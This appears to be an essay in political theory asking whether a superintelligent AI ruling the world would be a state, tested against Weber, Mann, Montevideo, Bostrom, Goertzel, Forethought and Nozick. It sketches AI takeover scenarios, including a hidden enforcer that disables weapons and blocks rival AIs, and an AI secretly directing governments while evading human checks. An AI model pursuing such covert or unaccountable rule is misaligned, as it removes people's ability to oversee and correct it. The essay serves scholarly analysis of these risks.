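# Would a governing superintelligence be a state?

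## What makes something a state, and what is being tested

A state is an organisation with final authority over a territory and the people in it. France and Brazil are states. A company, a church or a city council is not, although each makes rules and can penalise people for breaking them. Sociologists and lawyers have explained the distinction in different ways, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about hard cases such as countries in civil war and breakaway regions that govern themselves.

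Rule of the world by a superintelligent AI would be a harder case still. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. That definition concerns only ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Sanders and Casar, two members of the United States Congress, announced in September 2026, also considers power. Their ban would also cover AI systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Neither definition settles whether such a system, once it ruled, would be a state, a government without a state, or something for which political theory has no settled word. The standard definitions of a state were written with human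 rulers in mind, so any verdict on an AI extends them to a case their writers never considered.

### Weber's definition, clause by clause

Many political scientists start from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state. According to the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, a community is a state if, inside its own territory, it succeeds in claiming that it alone may legitimately use physical force or permit others to use it. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber 1947), a posthumous translation, gives a fuller definition, in which a state is a compulsory, continuously organised political association whose administrative staff successfully upholds that claim when enforcing the association's rules.

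An association is compulsory, in Weber's sense, if it has imposed its rules on everyone who fits some criterion such as birth or residence, whether or not they agreed to join. A state's rules bind even newborns and tourists changing planes, whereas a chess club's rules bind only the people who signed up. Weber counted even majority voting as imposition, because the outvoted have to submit. Compulsion alone does not make a state, since Weber also classed churches that claim people from birth as compulsory. He distinguished them from states by how they coerce people, with churches granting or refusing religious benefits and political associations using physical force.

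Continuous organisation means steady activity towards some purpose. A tax office opens every week, whereas a raiding party takes what it wants and goes home. For Weber, an organised group continues to exist as long as there is a probability that somebody will act to carry out its rules, even after every individual in it has changed.

The administrative staff are the officials, police and soldiers who carry out a ruler's orders. In Weber's definition, the staff, rather than the ruler, uphold the claim to the monopoly. Weber thought command could exist without a staff. The head of a household has none. A Bedouin chief who levies payments from passing caravans needs armed followers, but Weber found it conceivable that one person could do the same alone. That person would have "imperative control", the probability that a given group of people will obey a command, but would not be a state. An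 AI that enforces its laws with machines falls somewhere between a ruler with a staff and a ruler without one. The machines do the work of police, but Weber's staff have motives such as salary, loyalty or a sense of duty, and he treated their obedience as something that can fail. He never had to decide whether a robot is an official or a tool of the ruler.

Weber's monopoly of legitimate force allows people other than officials to use force, but in a modern state they need the state's permission. His own example is parents disciplining their children. He thought force was a state's last resort when other means have failed, not its main way of ruling. Whether a state "successfully" claims the monopoly is a question of fact and a matter of degree. "Legitimate" is used here in its sociological sense, meaning that the ruled believe the power is rightful. Whether it is rightful is a moral question,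 the one behind Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a private protection agency, and a state in Weber's sense can be morally indefensible.

A state's rules are territorial. They apply to people because of where they live or where they acted, not because of their family or faith.

Weber deliberately left purpose out of his definition of the state. Political associations have between them pursued every end, from feeding people to supporting the arts, but there is no end that all of them have pursued. If his definition is applied to machines, an AI's kindness has no bearing on whether it is a state, so the answer would be the same for one that cured every disease and one that worked people to death.

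### Why a lawyer may disagree

International lawyers use a different list, from Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American governments. It says a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by May 2016, but its definition is generally treated as the standard one, according to the American Society of International Law's reference entry *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*.

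The four criteria do not mention force, staff or the beliefs of the ruled. They require a government but do not specify how much it must control. Under Article 3, a state exists whether or not other states recognise it, though Somaliland's long wait for recognition has put that principle under strain. Article 4 departs most sharply from Weber by making a state's rights independent of its power to secure them. For Weber, an organisation that can no longer enforce its rules is ceasing to be a state.

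*Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) showed that the two approaches can give opposite results. The central governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had each at some time lost control of important parts of their countries, so by Weber's test those countries were for a while not states. In Biafra in Nigeria and Katanga in the Congo, rebels held an effective monopoly of force over large territories and populations for extended periods, which in Weber's terms gave them the essential mark of a state. Yet neither became a state in law, and all the recognised countries survived.

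Jackson and Rosberg concluded that a purely sociological definition cannot explain that survival, since the control that was supposed to hold these states together was often absent. They criticized the legal definition nearly as strongly, because its term "effective government" described Kenya much better than Uganda, although the two had the same legal standing. They called the facts of control empirical statehood and the legal standing juridical statehood. A sociologist and a lawyer could therefore disagree about Chad around 1980 without either being mistaken, because the sociologist is asking who can enforce rules there and the lawyer is asking who holds the country's rights and duties.

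By extension, an AI that seized control everywhere would resemble Biafra, with control but no standing. The governments it had stripped of power would resemble Chad. The fourth Montevideo criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, also fits oddly, because a state that had absorbed all the others would have none left to deal with. The better reading seems to be that a state can have this capacity without using it, but the drafters plainly assumed a world of many states.

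### Mann: binding rules from a centre

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) kept most of the usual Weberian definition of a state but dropped the monopoly of the means of violence. Mann's state has its own distinct institutions and personnel. Its political relations radiate from a centre across a demarcated territory, where it has a monopoly of authoritative, binding rule-making.

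The reason is that armies and states reach different distances. Troops can control everyday behaviour only near where they are stationed. Much further away, they can still set broad limits, because people who rebel or refuse tribute can expect a punitive expedition. Mann's contemporary example was Britain's expedition to the Falklands, which could defeat Argentina, and do so again, but could not give the islands a political future. Economic power differs from both. Mann said that General Motors rules the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit. In *A theory of the modern state*, Mann (2013) still separated military from political power, though he granted that modern states formally monopolise the means of military violence.

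Mann also distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but rather little infrastructural power over anyone out of his sight. Today's democracies are the reverse. They can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day, but their leaders cannot kill their opponents or confiscate property at will. Mann called a state strong in both respects authoritarian. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came near this type, though Mann suspected that their despotism had weakened their infrastructural power somewhat. A superintelligence with enough sensors and machines might not face that trade-off, and could then have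 both kinds of power in full, which no historical state has had.

### State, government and governance

Robinson observed in *The Distinction Between State and Government* (2013) that people often use "state" and "government" interchangeably. This is harmless for most purposes, but here the difference matters. The Open University's *So, what is the state?* gives the usual meaning of government as a group of ministers. Britain got a new government on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took office as the seventh prime minister in ten years, as Schumacher reported in *UK* (2026). A British passport issued the week before remained valid the week after, because the state issues passports, and the state had not changed. A textbook from W. W. Norton calls what remains when leaders and policies go "the machinery of politics". This machinery can survive coups as well as elections. Jackson and Rosberg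 counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 African countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981, and none of those countries ceased to exist.

Governance is wider than either, covering any arrangement that produces and maintains rules for a group. Residents of an apartment block who draw up a laundry rota and enforce it through disapproval have governance without a government. Held describes stateless societies that worked in a similar way, with family or kin groups settling disputes and custom shaping most dealings between people. Mann doubted that this could work on a large scale, because custom fails when new problems arise, bargaining over everything is slow and divisive, and force alone does not last. He argued that complex societies have therefore always had some centre that makes binding rules.

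An AI could therefore take over a state's government while the state continues to exist. It could also provide governance to the whole world without being a government.

### Three arrangements of AI rule

"An AI rules the world" is too vague to test against any of these definitions. Three versions of it differ in ways that matter for the test, as the example of a baker in Lyon will show. All three could be singletons, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as world orders with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

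Under the *open ruler*, an AI issues laws publicly and enforces them with machines it commands. The baker reads the new hygiene rules in the AI's gazette, pays tax to the AI, and takes a quarrel with a supplier to the AI's court. If she ignores a judgment, a machine seizes her oven. Everyone knows the AI is in charge. This arrangement is the most like a state, but it is doubtful whether machines can be a staff, and whether people accept the rule as rightful or merely give in to it.

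The *background enforcer* prevents a few things, such as war or the building of rival AIs, and is otherwise unseen. The baker votes in French elections, pays French taxes, deals with French inspectors and may never notice the AI, but a general who orders an invasion will find that the missiles do not launch. LessWrong's *Singleton* allows for a supreme power of this sort, which need not manage everything in its domain and can permit many forms of organisation inside it. In Mann's terms, the enforcer has the striking radius of an army but hardly any of the rule-making of a state. Weber's terms give a less certain result. If leaving the French police alone amounts to permitting them, as a state permits parents to discipline children, then the enforcer might indirectly hold the monopoly of force. But people cannot believe a power is legitimate if they do not know it exists, so a perfectly hidden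 enforcer would fail Weber's legitimacy requirement.

The *ruler through existing governments* leaves today's states in place while their governments do what the AI decides. Parliament still debates and ministers still sign, and the baker, whose tax demand still comes from the French Republic, may not know that the AI makes the decisions. Weber described somewhat similar cases. He distinguished groups whose leaders act on the authority of the group's own rules from groups whose leaders are under the authority of outsiders, as in Alsace-Lorraine when the Kaiser appointed its governor. He thought a group that takes both its rules and its leaders from outside is usually best treated as part of a larger body, as a regiment is part of an army. By that reasoning France would be part of a larger body, but it is unclear what that body would be. A lawyer might still count France as a state because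 it has a population, a territory, a government and working embassies. However, Ian Brownlie, the legal scholar whose textbook Jackson and Rosberg used, equated the fourth Montevideo criterion with independence, which a government that obeys an AI has arguably lost.

### What turns on the answer

Theories about how states form and last apply only to things that are states in the theory's own sense. For example, Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, predicts a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, so an AI that monopolised violence without legitimacy would not fulfil the prediction. Immanuel Kant, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), feared that a universal monarchy would end "in the graveyard of freedom", but also expected it to fall apart because laws lose their force as a government's range increases. That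 expectation assumes that the government has limited infrastructural power, so that distance weakens its rule. Kant's reason for expecting collapse would therefore not apply to an AI that could watch and act everywhere at once, though his reason for fearing tyranny still would.

Statehood also affects an AI's legal duties and rights. Under the Montevideo Convention, a state may not intervene in the affairs of another, must settle disputes peacefully, and must give foreigners and nationals the same legal protection. An AI that was not a state would have none of these duties under the convention, but it would also lack a state's rights, including the rights under Article 3 to defend its integrity and organise itself as it sees fit. Classifying an AI as a state in order to restrain it would therefore also give it these rights. If the AI ruled through existing governments, the duties would presumably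 stay with those states, which would be responsible for decisions they had not made.

People have also developed safeguards against their own rulers. According to Mann, democratic leaders do not simply seize what they want because voters can remove them, financiers and the law constrain them, and officials cannot change the basic rules without a large social movement behind them. An older check is that a ruler's staff may refuse to obey. Weber treated it as an open question in each case how far officials will obey new orders from the supreme authority, and Jackson and Rosberg judged that African rulers feared their own military more than any other internal opponent. An open ruler with an army of machines has no soldiers who might refuse, and needs no financiers. A background enforcer holds no office that voters could remove it from. Only a ruler that works through existing governments still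 depends on ministers, clerks and police officers, who could stop cooperating if they knew whose orders they were carrying out.

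## Bostrom's singleton: supreme power defined without reference to the state

Weber, Mann and the Montevideo Convention all described an organisation in charge of a territory. Bostrom's singleton is instead a world order with a single agency at the top. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

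Bostrom's definition covers taxes and borders, which are the business of states, but it differs from a definition of a world state because it requires only the ability to control them. An agency that could tax everyone but never did would still be a singleton, whereas an organisation that could make rules for a territory but never did would hardly be a state in Weber's or Mann's sense. A singleton also cannot have independent rivals within reach, whereas France is a state even though Germany exists. Bostrom wrote that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

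### From a world republic to a moral code

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons begin with two familiar kinds of rule, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So could a human mind that ran on a computer, became superintelligent and came to dominate the world.

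Other examples have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced people and cultures might converge on much the same values, and the agency would then be those values together with everyone who held them. Or a single moral code might spread across the world, perhaps one that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people had adopted it and could spot and penalise those who had not, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join too. A merchant who rejected the code, for example, might find that nobody would trade with her.

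Bostrom's closest example to the background enforcer is a superintelligent machine whose presence would be "virtually undetectable" in people's day-to-day dealings. It would enforce a few background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, or carry out other minimal governmental tasks. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton must have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement. He wrote that world government in the ordinary sense is "only one type of singleton among many". He did not say whether the hidden machine is a world government, but the remark makes most sense if it is not.

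Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pictured something similar in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He imagined that a beneficial superintelligence ought to give the world better rules, after which people would notice it no more than they notice the laws of physics, and then disappear once they could do without it. He added that this was only his own idea of a good outcome, and that the builders of such an AI should not program their personal ideas into it.

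### Why Bostrom wanted the concept so abstract

According to Bostrom, a republic, a dictator and a moral code could all have the ability to solve global coordination problems, which many independent powers may be unable to solve even when all of them would gain from a solution. In an arms race, each side would be better off if both stopped, but neither dares to stop alone. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled such a race, which would use up the resources the colonists were competing for. An intelligent species that can solve such problems may have a very different long-term future from one that cannot, and it makes little difference to that forecast whether a parliament or a machine solves them.

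The emphasis on results goes back to the idea's early days. In the mailing-list post *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He was sure, however, that a singleton did not need one mind and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. He left open what the world would be efficient at.

This abstraction leaves out most of what political theorists study. It leaves out legitimacy, in both senses, because a dictator whom everyone loathes and a republic that everyone supports are equally singletons if they are equally secure. It leaves out law because control does not have to take the form of commands. A state forbids a general to launch missiles and punishes him if he does, whereas the hidden machine makes the missiles fail without giving him any command to obey or disobey. A singleton also doesn't need offices,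 the posts that outlast the people who hold them, because a machine that never dies or retires needs no successor. Nor does it need members. Bostrom wrote that a singleton's inhabitants *could* decide its goals, directly or through elected representatives, but his definition is met even if people merely live in its domain and have no part in it.

Bostrom did worry about bad singletons. A badly run state today faces pressure from outside. It may lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration, be invaded or face reformers inspired by a better-run neighbour. A singleton with no outside rival would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Pressure from insiders, through elections or a refusal to carry out orders, depends on offices and staff, which the definition of a singleton does not guarantee. So if we know that an AI is a singleton, we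 know that the outside checks are gone, but not whether any inside ones remain.

Hanson, replying to Yudkowsky, warned that many people would see the attempt to build an AI to take over the world "as an act of war against them", however fair its makers thought its goals were. His objection concerns legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning whether people would accept such a power, and it would apply equally to a singleton that solved every coordination problem on Bostrom's list.

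### Can a moral code decide anything?

It is doubtful whether shared values or a moral code can be a "decision-making agency" at all. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List says an agent must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs. He thinks that firms, courts and whole states meet these conditions, because social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as agents. Workers on strike, or villagers who join forces to provide a public good, achieve something together but do not form such an agent, because each person still decides individually.

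A world of people with the same values looks more like the villagers than like the firm. Suppose everyone agrees that saving lives comes first, but astronomers disagree about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Half of humanity wants to deflect it. The other half thinks it will miss, and that trying to deflect it might make it hit. Because they disagree about the facts, nothing they do could count as a decision of the whole, even though they share a goal. A moral code leaves the same problem wherever it has no rule for the case. People could settle such disputes with a procedure, such as a vote or a panel of astronomers whose finding binds everyone, and the result might well be a group agent in List's sense. But a central body that makes binding decisions for everyone on Earth already meets much of Mann's definition of a state.

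A code might pass a looser test. As List explains, the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional agent if treating it as one helps predict what it does. Pablo's entry on singletons on the Effective Altruism Forum uses a similar standard, requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. If a code settled nearly everything in advance, an observer from another planet might be able to predict humanity's behaviour as though it had one mind. Bostrom probably meant something like this. He required the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, and he said shared values would be an agency "in the broad sense intended here". List, however, treats this kind of predictability as good evidence of agency, not as agency itself. By that stricter standard, a complete code would coordinate the world without anybody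 deciding anything, and it would be more accurate to call it governance than a singleton.

### Where states and singletons part

The concepts of a singleton and a state overlap only partly, because a singleton does not have to be a state and most states are not singletons. The table uses Weber's definition of a state.

| | State | Not a state |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | A world republic with no independent colony within reach | A hidden machine that prevents wars and rival AIs |
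| **Not a singleton** | France, or a world republic with an independent colony on Mars | A chess club or a multinational company |

A regime can change its place in the table with little change to the regime itself. If a Martian colony broke away from the world republic and could defend itself, the republic would cease to be a singleton, though its courts, police and tax offices on Earth carried on as before. If the subjects of a world dictatorship stopped believing in its right to rule and obeyed only from fear, it would cease to be a state on a strict reading of Weber, but it would still be a singleton as long as nobody could overthrow it.

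None of the sources places an AI in such a table, so what follows is inference. An AI that rules openly belongs in the top row. Its column depends on whether machines can be a staff and whether people accept its rule as rightful, questions that Weber left open. An AI that rules through existing governments creates a case that occupies more than one cell. France would still be a state and not a singleton, while the AI that directed France and every other government would be a singleton and perhaps not a state.

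The background enforcer seems to belong at the top right, but it may not meet Bostrom's requirement of control over taxation and territory. By preventing wars, it would stop countries from taking land by force, though not from trading it by treaty, and it would leave taxes alone. If it could take control of both and simply chooses not to, it qualifies. But if its builders gave it goals that would never let it levy a tax, it would have the machines to do so but could never want to, and Bostrom's definition does not settle whether that counts as an ability.

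### An AI nanny and a governing board

Proposals for supreme power differ on who should hold it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an AI to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely. He returned to the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the upheaval that would follow if AI greatly surpassed human intelligence.

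The nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a huge number of robots, and be connected to home automation systems, factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. The 2012 article also considered a nanny that would hold off the Singularity for ever, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay's premise that a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable.

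Goertzel compared the nanny to government, calling both odious but necessary given what people are like. When faced with the objection that setting one up would require a world government, he agreed that it would, "sort of". He said that either some party would have to install the nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a forum post, objects to the first route on the grounds that a company that wants to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI must gain control of all the governments on Earth, and it is unclear why they would let it.

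*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a project might get that control without having set out to. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. If the first project to build it can make the AI follow chosen aims, somebody has to choose them. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to any constitution written for the AI. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a world government in fact, though it could still choose to give power away. Forethought considered a private company the least likely to reach this position, because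 its own government could monitor it and step in.

Forethought tentatively concluded that the possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run such a project under an interim agreement, with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once had. Its tentative design gives countries fixed and weighted votes. If each country had one vote, people in around a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Giving each person one vote would shift power to whichever country could increase its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

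Neither Goertzel nor Forethought measured their proposals against a definition of the state. Forethought's project is closer to a state, mainly because of its board. Board seats are offices, and the board would continue to exist after all its members had changed. The project also has members with votes and a known procedure for replacing the whole arrangement. Goertzel's nanny has a stronger claim in one respect, because its robots and sensors would reach into every home and give it more infrastructural power than any state has had. But it issues no public laws and has no posts that anyone could fill. Its nearest equivalent to the consent of the governed is its own estimate of what the majority would think, made without a vote. It is supposed to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, but they could not overrule it. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to an imagined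 critic who asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw after the nanny was running and nobody could undo the mistake.

The nanny's inhibitions are the closest thing it has to a constitution, and they constrain it only if its builders designed them correctly. According to *Nanny AI*, a summary of the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building an AI that reliably shares human values. Goertzel thought building a nanny would be much easier. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, building a nanny first would postpone little of that work.

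Forethought's project would still not be a world state at first. If it kept its promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, it would not make binding rules for them, and would look more like an overwhelmingly strong alliance. Forethought holds that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, apparently meaning moral legitimacy. But billions of people in excluded countries would have had no say in the project and might not regard its power as rightful. Unlike in any of the three arrangements, the humans on the board would rule and the superintelligence would carry out their orders. If the project became a world state, the AI would be its administrative staff.

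### An artificial man made of people

If an AI did rule by itself, it would not be the first powerful agent people had built. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state "an Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than natural men and intended for their protection. The book's frontispiece shows a giant whose body is made of people. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, builds on the comparison in *The Handover* (2023). He treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers, and argues that they transformed human life so thoroughly that the change should be called the First Singularity.

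Runciman does not think that Hobbes's state was an AI, however. Hobbes never credited it with an intelligence of its own, and believed that groups tend to be stupider than the individuals in them. The state does have reach, because many people acting together can do what one cannot. The economist E. Glen Weyl, by contrast, holds that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, as Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reported. If he is right, some superintelligences may already be states. But his usage stretches the word well beyond Bostrom's definition, since governments can field armies and still make decisions that any one of their officials could see were foolish.

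In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Micha Elsner (2025) compares superintelligent systems made up of many agents to states. Both combine different intelligences to achieve what no individual could, so Elsner looks to political philosophy for ways to control such systems. Checks and balances and the philosopher Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy describe how constituents' preferences limit what a state does, and something similar might limit an AI.

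The difficulty is that people are the constituents of a state but only the makers of an AI. A group agent cannot act unless some of its members act, as List points out, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. If every French official, judge and soldier stayed at home tomorrow, the French state could do nothing, but an AI that ruled openly and had its own machines could carry on even if everyone on Earth stayed at home. Such a ruler might consist of ten thousand AI agents that check and balance one another, but it would then be limited by those agents' preferences, and people would benefit only if enough of the agents wanted them to.

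Hobbes's theory does have room for an AI as monarch. He preferred monarchy and accepted that the monarch might be a fool, because he cared most that somebody was in charge. An AI could take the monarch's place and direct an artificial man still made of people. This describes an AI that rules through existing governments fairly well, and such an AI would hold a state's power without being a state. An AI that ruled openly would have no such body, since people would live under it without being parts of it.

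Weber leaves it less clear whether a state needs human parts, since he thought an organised group could survive the replacement of every individual in it. If France replaced its tax clerks with machines, then its inspectors, then its soldiers, no single replacement would obviously end the French state. A state could lose nearly all its human parts through such replacements without any AI having seized power. Runciman notes that states have never entirely escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change this. Elsner warns that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

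## Nozick's protection agency: the monopoly on legitimate force

A power can be supreme without having any right to rule. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether any state could have that right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he answered with a story in which a private security business becomes a state without anyone intending it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he concluded that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing more. The story is relevant to AI because Nozick's state starts out supplying a single service, as the background enforcer would.

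Nozick was replying to anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that firms could sell protection like any other service. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) retells a dilemma that the anarchist Roy Childs put to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state, in an open letter in 1969. When a citizen of a minimal state prefers a rival protection service, the state must either shut the rival down or let it trade. If it shuts the rival down, it uses force against people who have done nothing wrong. If it lets the rival trade, it gives up its monopoly and is no longer a state. Nozick tried to show that a state could keep its monopoly without violating anyone's rights.

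### How a business becomes a state

Nozick begins with John Locke's state of nature, a condition without government. People have rights to their lives, liberty and possessions, and they may defend those rights, demand compensation and punish offenders. But they are biased judges of their own quarrels, their feuds drag on, and the weak cannot enforce their rights against the strong. So neighbours form associations in which all members come to the aid of anyone who calls. Everyone is then always on duty, and a paranoid member can call the others out over nothing. The associations adopt procedures for finding out who is in the right, and entrepreneurs begin to sell protection policies at various prices.

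Several agencies now operate in the same area, and sometimes they disagree, for example about whether one agency's client stole from another's. If two agencies fight and the same one always wins, the loser's clients leave it. If each wins near its own headquarters, clients move house or change agency, and a border forms between the two. If they are evenly matched, they tire of expensive battles and set up a court of appeal that both obey, which makes them parts of one federal system. In each case nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system. Nozick thought that protection, unlike bread, tends towards monopoly because its worth depends on how strong the other suppliers are. An agency cannot protect its clients from the clients of a stronger one.

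Nozick then asked whether the dominant agency is a state. He held that a state must have the right sort of monopoly over the use of force in its territory and must protect the rights of everyone there. The agency seems to fail both conditions, because some people, whom he called independents, enforce their own rights instead of joining, and the agency protects only those who pay.

He therefore described two stages. An *ultraminimal state* has a monopoly over all force except what people need for immediate self-defence, but protects only those who pay for protection. A *minimal state* has the same monopoly and protects everyone.

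The agency reaches the first stage by restricting risky private justice. Suppose an independent reads tea leaves to identify criminals and concludes that one of the agency's clients is guilty. Nozick held that people may resist being punished under a procedure that is unfair, unreliable or not shown to be reliable, and that clients can ask their agency to resist for them. The agency may therefore punish anyone who punishes its clients using a procedure that it judges unfair or unreliable, or knows too little about, even if the client was guilty. It publishes a list of the procedures it considers reliable, but Nozick denied that it may punish people merely for using a procedure it has not approved in advance.

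The agency claims no special right to do this. The independent has the same right to resist the agency's procedures if they are defective. But only the agency is strong enough to act freely on its own opinion of which procedures are defective. Nozick called this a *de facto* monopoly, meaning one that exists without an exclusive right.

The agency reaches the second stage by compensating the independents. Nozick compared them to an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The epileptic might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so the people made safer by the ban owe him something, such as the cost of taxis minus what he would have spent on a car. An independent who may no longer punish the agency's clients is at a similar disadvantage, since he cannot credibly threaten a client who robs him. The agency can compensate him most cheaply by protecting him against its clients, at a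 reduced price if he cannot afford the full one. Nozick counted an agency that does this as a minimal state, although it stays out of quarrels between two independents.

Nozick acknowledged two weak points in his argument. The people running an ultraminimal state have a moral duty to pay the compensation, but he had no proof that self-interest would also lead them to pay it. He had also relaxed the definition of a state in Weber's tradition, which requires a state to claim that only it can authorise violence. The agency doesn't claim this. Nozick thought there was a very strong case for counting a de facto monopoly as enough, but he sometimes wrote "statelike entity" as a reminder of the change.

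### The equally careful rival

It is easy to justify banning someone who judges guilt by reading tea leaves. Mack's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, considers the harder case of a small agency that copies the dominant agency's procedures exactly. Its trials are just as safe, so the dominant agency cannot ban them as risky. At most it can insist on inspecting them, and ban them if the small agency refuses. But the small agency has the same right to inspect the dominant one, which leaves open why the dominant agency should supervise the small one and not the reverse.

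Nozick replies that nothing entitles the dominant agency to its position. A rival agency has the same right but lacks the power to use it. Mack compares them to two people who notice an abandoned $20 bill on the pavement. Either may take it, and whoever gets there first does not wrong the other.

This answers the charge that the agency has claimed a privilege, but the comparison makes the agency look better than it should, because the slower walker loses a windfall while the small agency loses control of a business it was already running honestly. Warren goes further and argues that Nozick's attempt to justify the state fails at every step.

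The reply is even harder to accept if the dominant agency is a superintelligence, a case Nozick never considered. Nozick said that people must tolerate procedures about as reliable as their own and may forbid only those that are far riskier. Human courts sometimes convict innocent people. A superintelligence might do so much less often that it would consider jury trials far riskier than its own procedures. By Nozick's reasoning, it could then forbid every court on Earth to try its clients without claiming any right that the courts lacked, and its judgment of the courts might be correct.

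A governing superintelligence would still owe compensation, but Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot remedy infringing the procedural rights of people who never consented. If she is right, an AI that overruled people's courts could not make up for it by curing their diseases.

Mack also asks what would restrain Nozick's state. It is a business, with customers instead of citizens and a chief executive instead of a president, and it has no constitution. Competition restrains ordinary businesses, but this one decides whether its competitors' methods are acceptable. Nozick allowed that a rival could still try to win its customers away. A rival probably could not win customers away from a superintelligence, particularly one that prevented anybody from building another.

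### What the background enforcer protects

The background enforcer makes the baker in Lyon safer from invasion. But if a burglar empties her till, she depends on the French police, and if they are corrupt she may have nobody to turn to. Even an ultraminimal state protects its customers from theft and assault, whereas the enforcer has no customers and may protect people's rights only against the few dangers it was built to prevent.

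An enforcer that stops only wars could even leave some people worse off. Suppose a government is imprisoning members of a minority, who take up arms to free their relatives. The enforcer treats the uprising as a war and disables their weapons, but lets the arrests continue because they are not a war. Nozick's principle of compensation would seem to apply, since the enforcer has stopped these people from defending themselves in order to keep others safe. The obvious compensation would be to protect them from unjust arrest. But the enforcer would then have to decide which arrests were unjust, which would bring it closer to being a minimal state. If it refused to protect them, it would fail Nozick's second condition.

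It is less clear whether the enforcer has the monopoly that Nozick's first condition requires. It decides whether anyone may start a war, but it does not intervene in bar fights. That may not matter much, because Nozick accepted that states can exist alongside the Mafia and other groups that use force without permission. Secrecy is a greater obstacle. Before he relaxed Weber's condition, Nozick had said that a state must at least announce that it will punish unauthorised force as best it can. Warren likewise defines a state as an organisation that "claims and exercises" a monopoly on the central uses of coercive force. A hidden enforcer exercises some control over force but makes no such announcement or claim. Warren's definition does suit an AI better than Weber's in one respect, because it replaces Weber's "human community" with an organisation, though Warren gave no sign of having machines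 in mind.

The ban on rival AIs raises a separate problem. Nozick argued that a dominant agency may not forbid people to join a competitor just because it might one day become strong enough to attack. He compared this to war, where a country may strike another that is about to attack but not one that is merely growing stronger. He thought the difference was not simply one of probability. Suppose a country has started the countdown on a device that has a small chance of conquering its neighbour. The neighbour may act in self-defence, even if an ordinary military build-up would be just as likely to end in conquest. Once the countdown is running, the harm can happen without anyone making another wrong decision, whereas a country that is only building up its army would still have to decide to attack.

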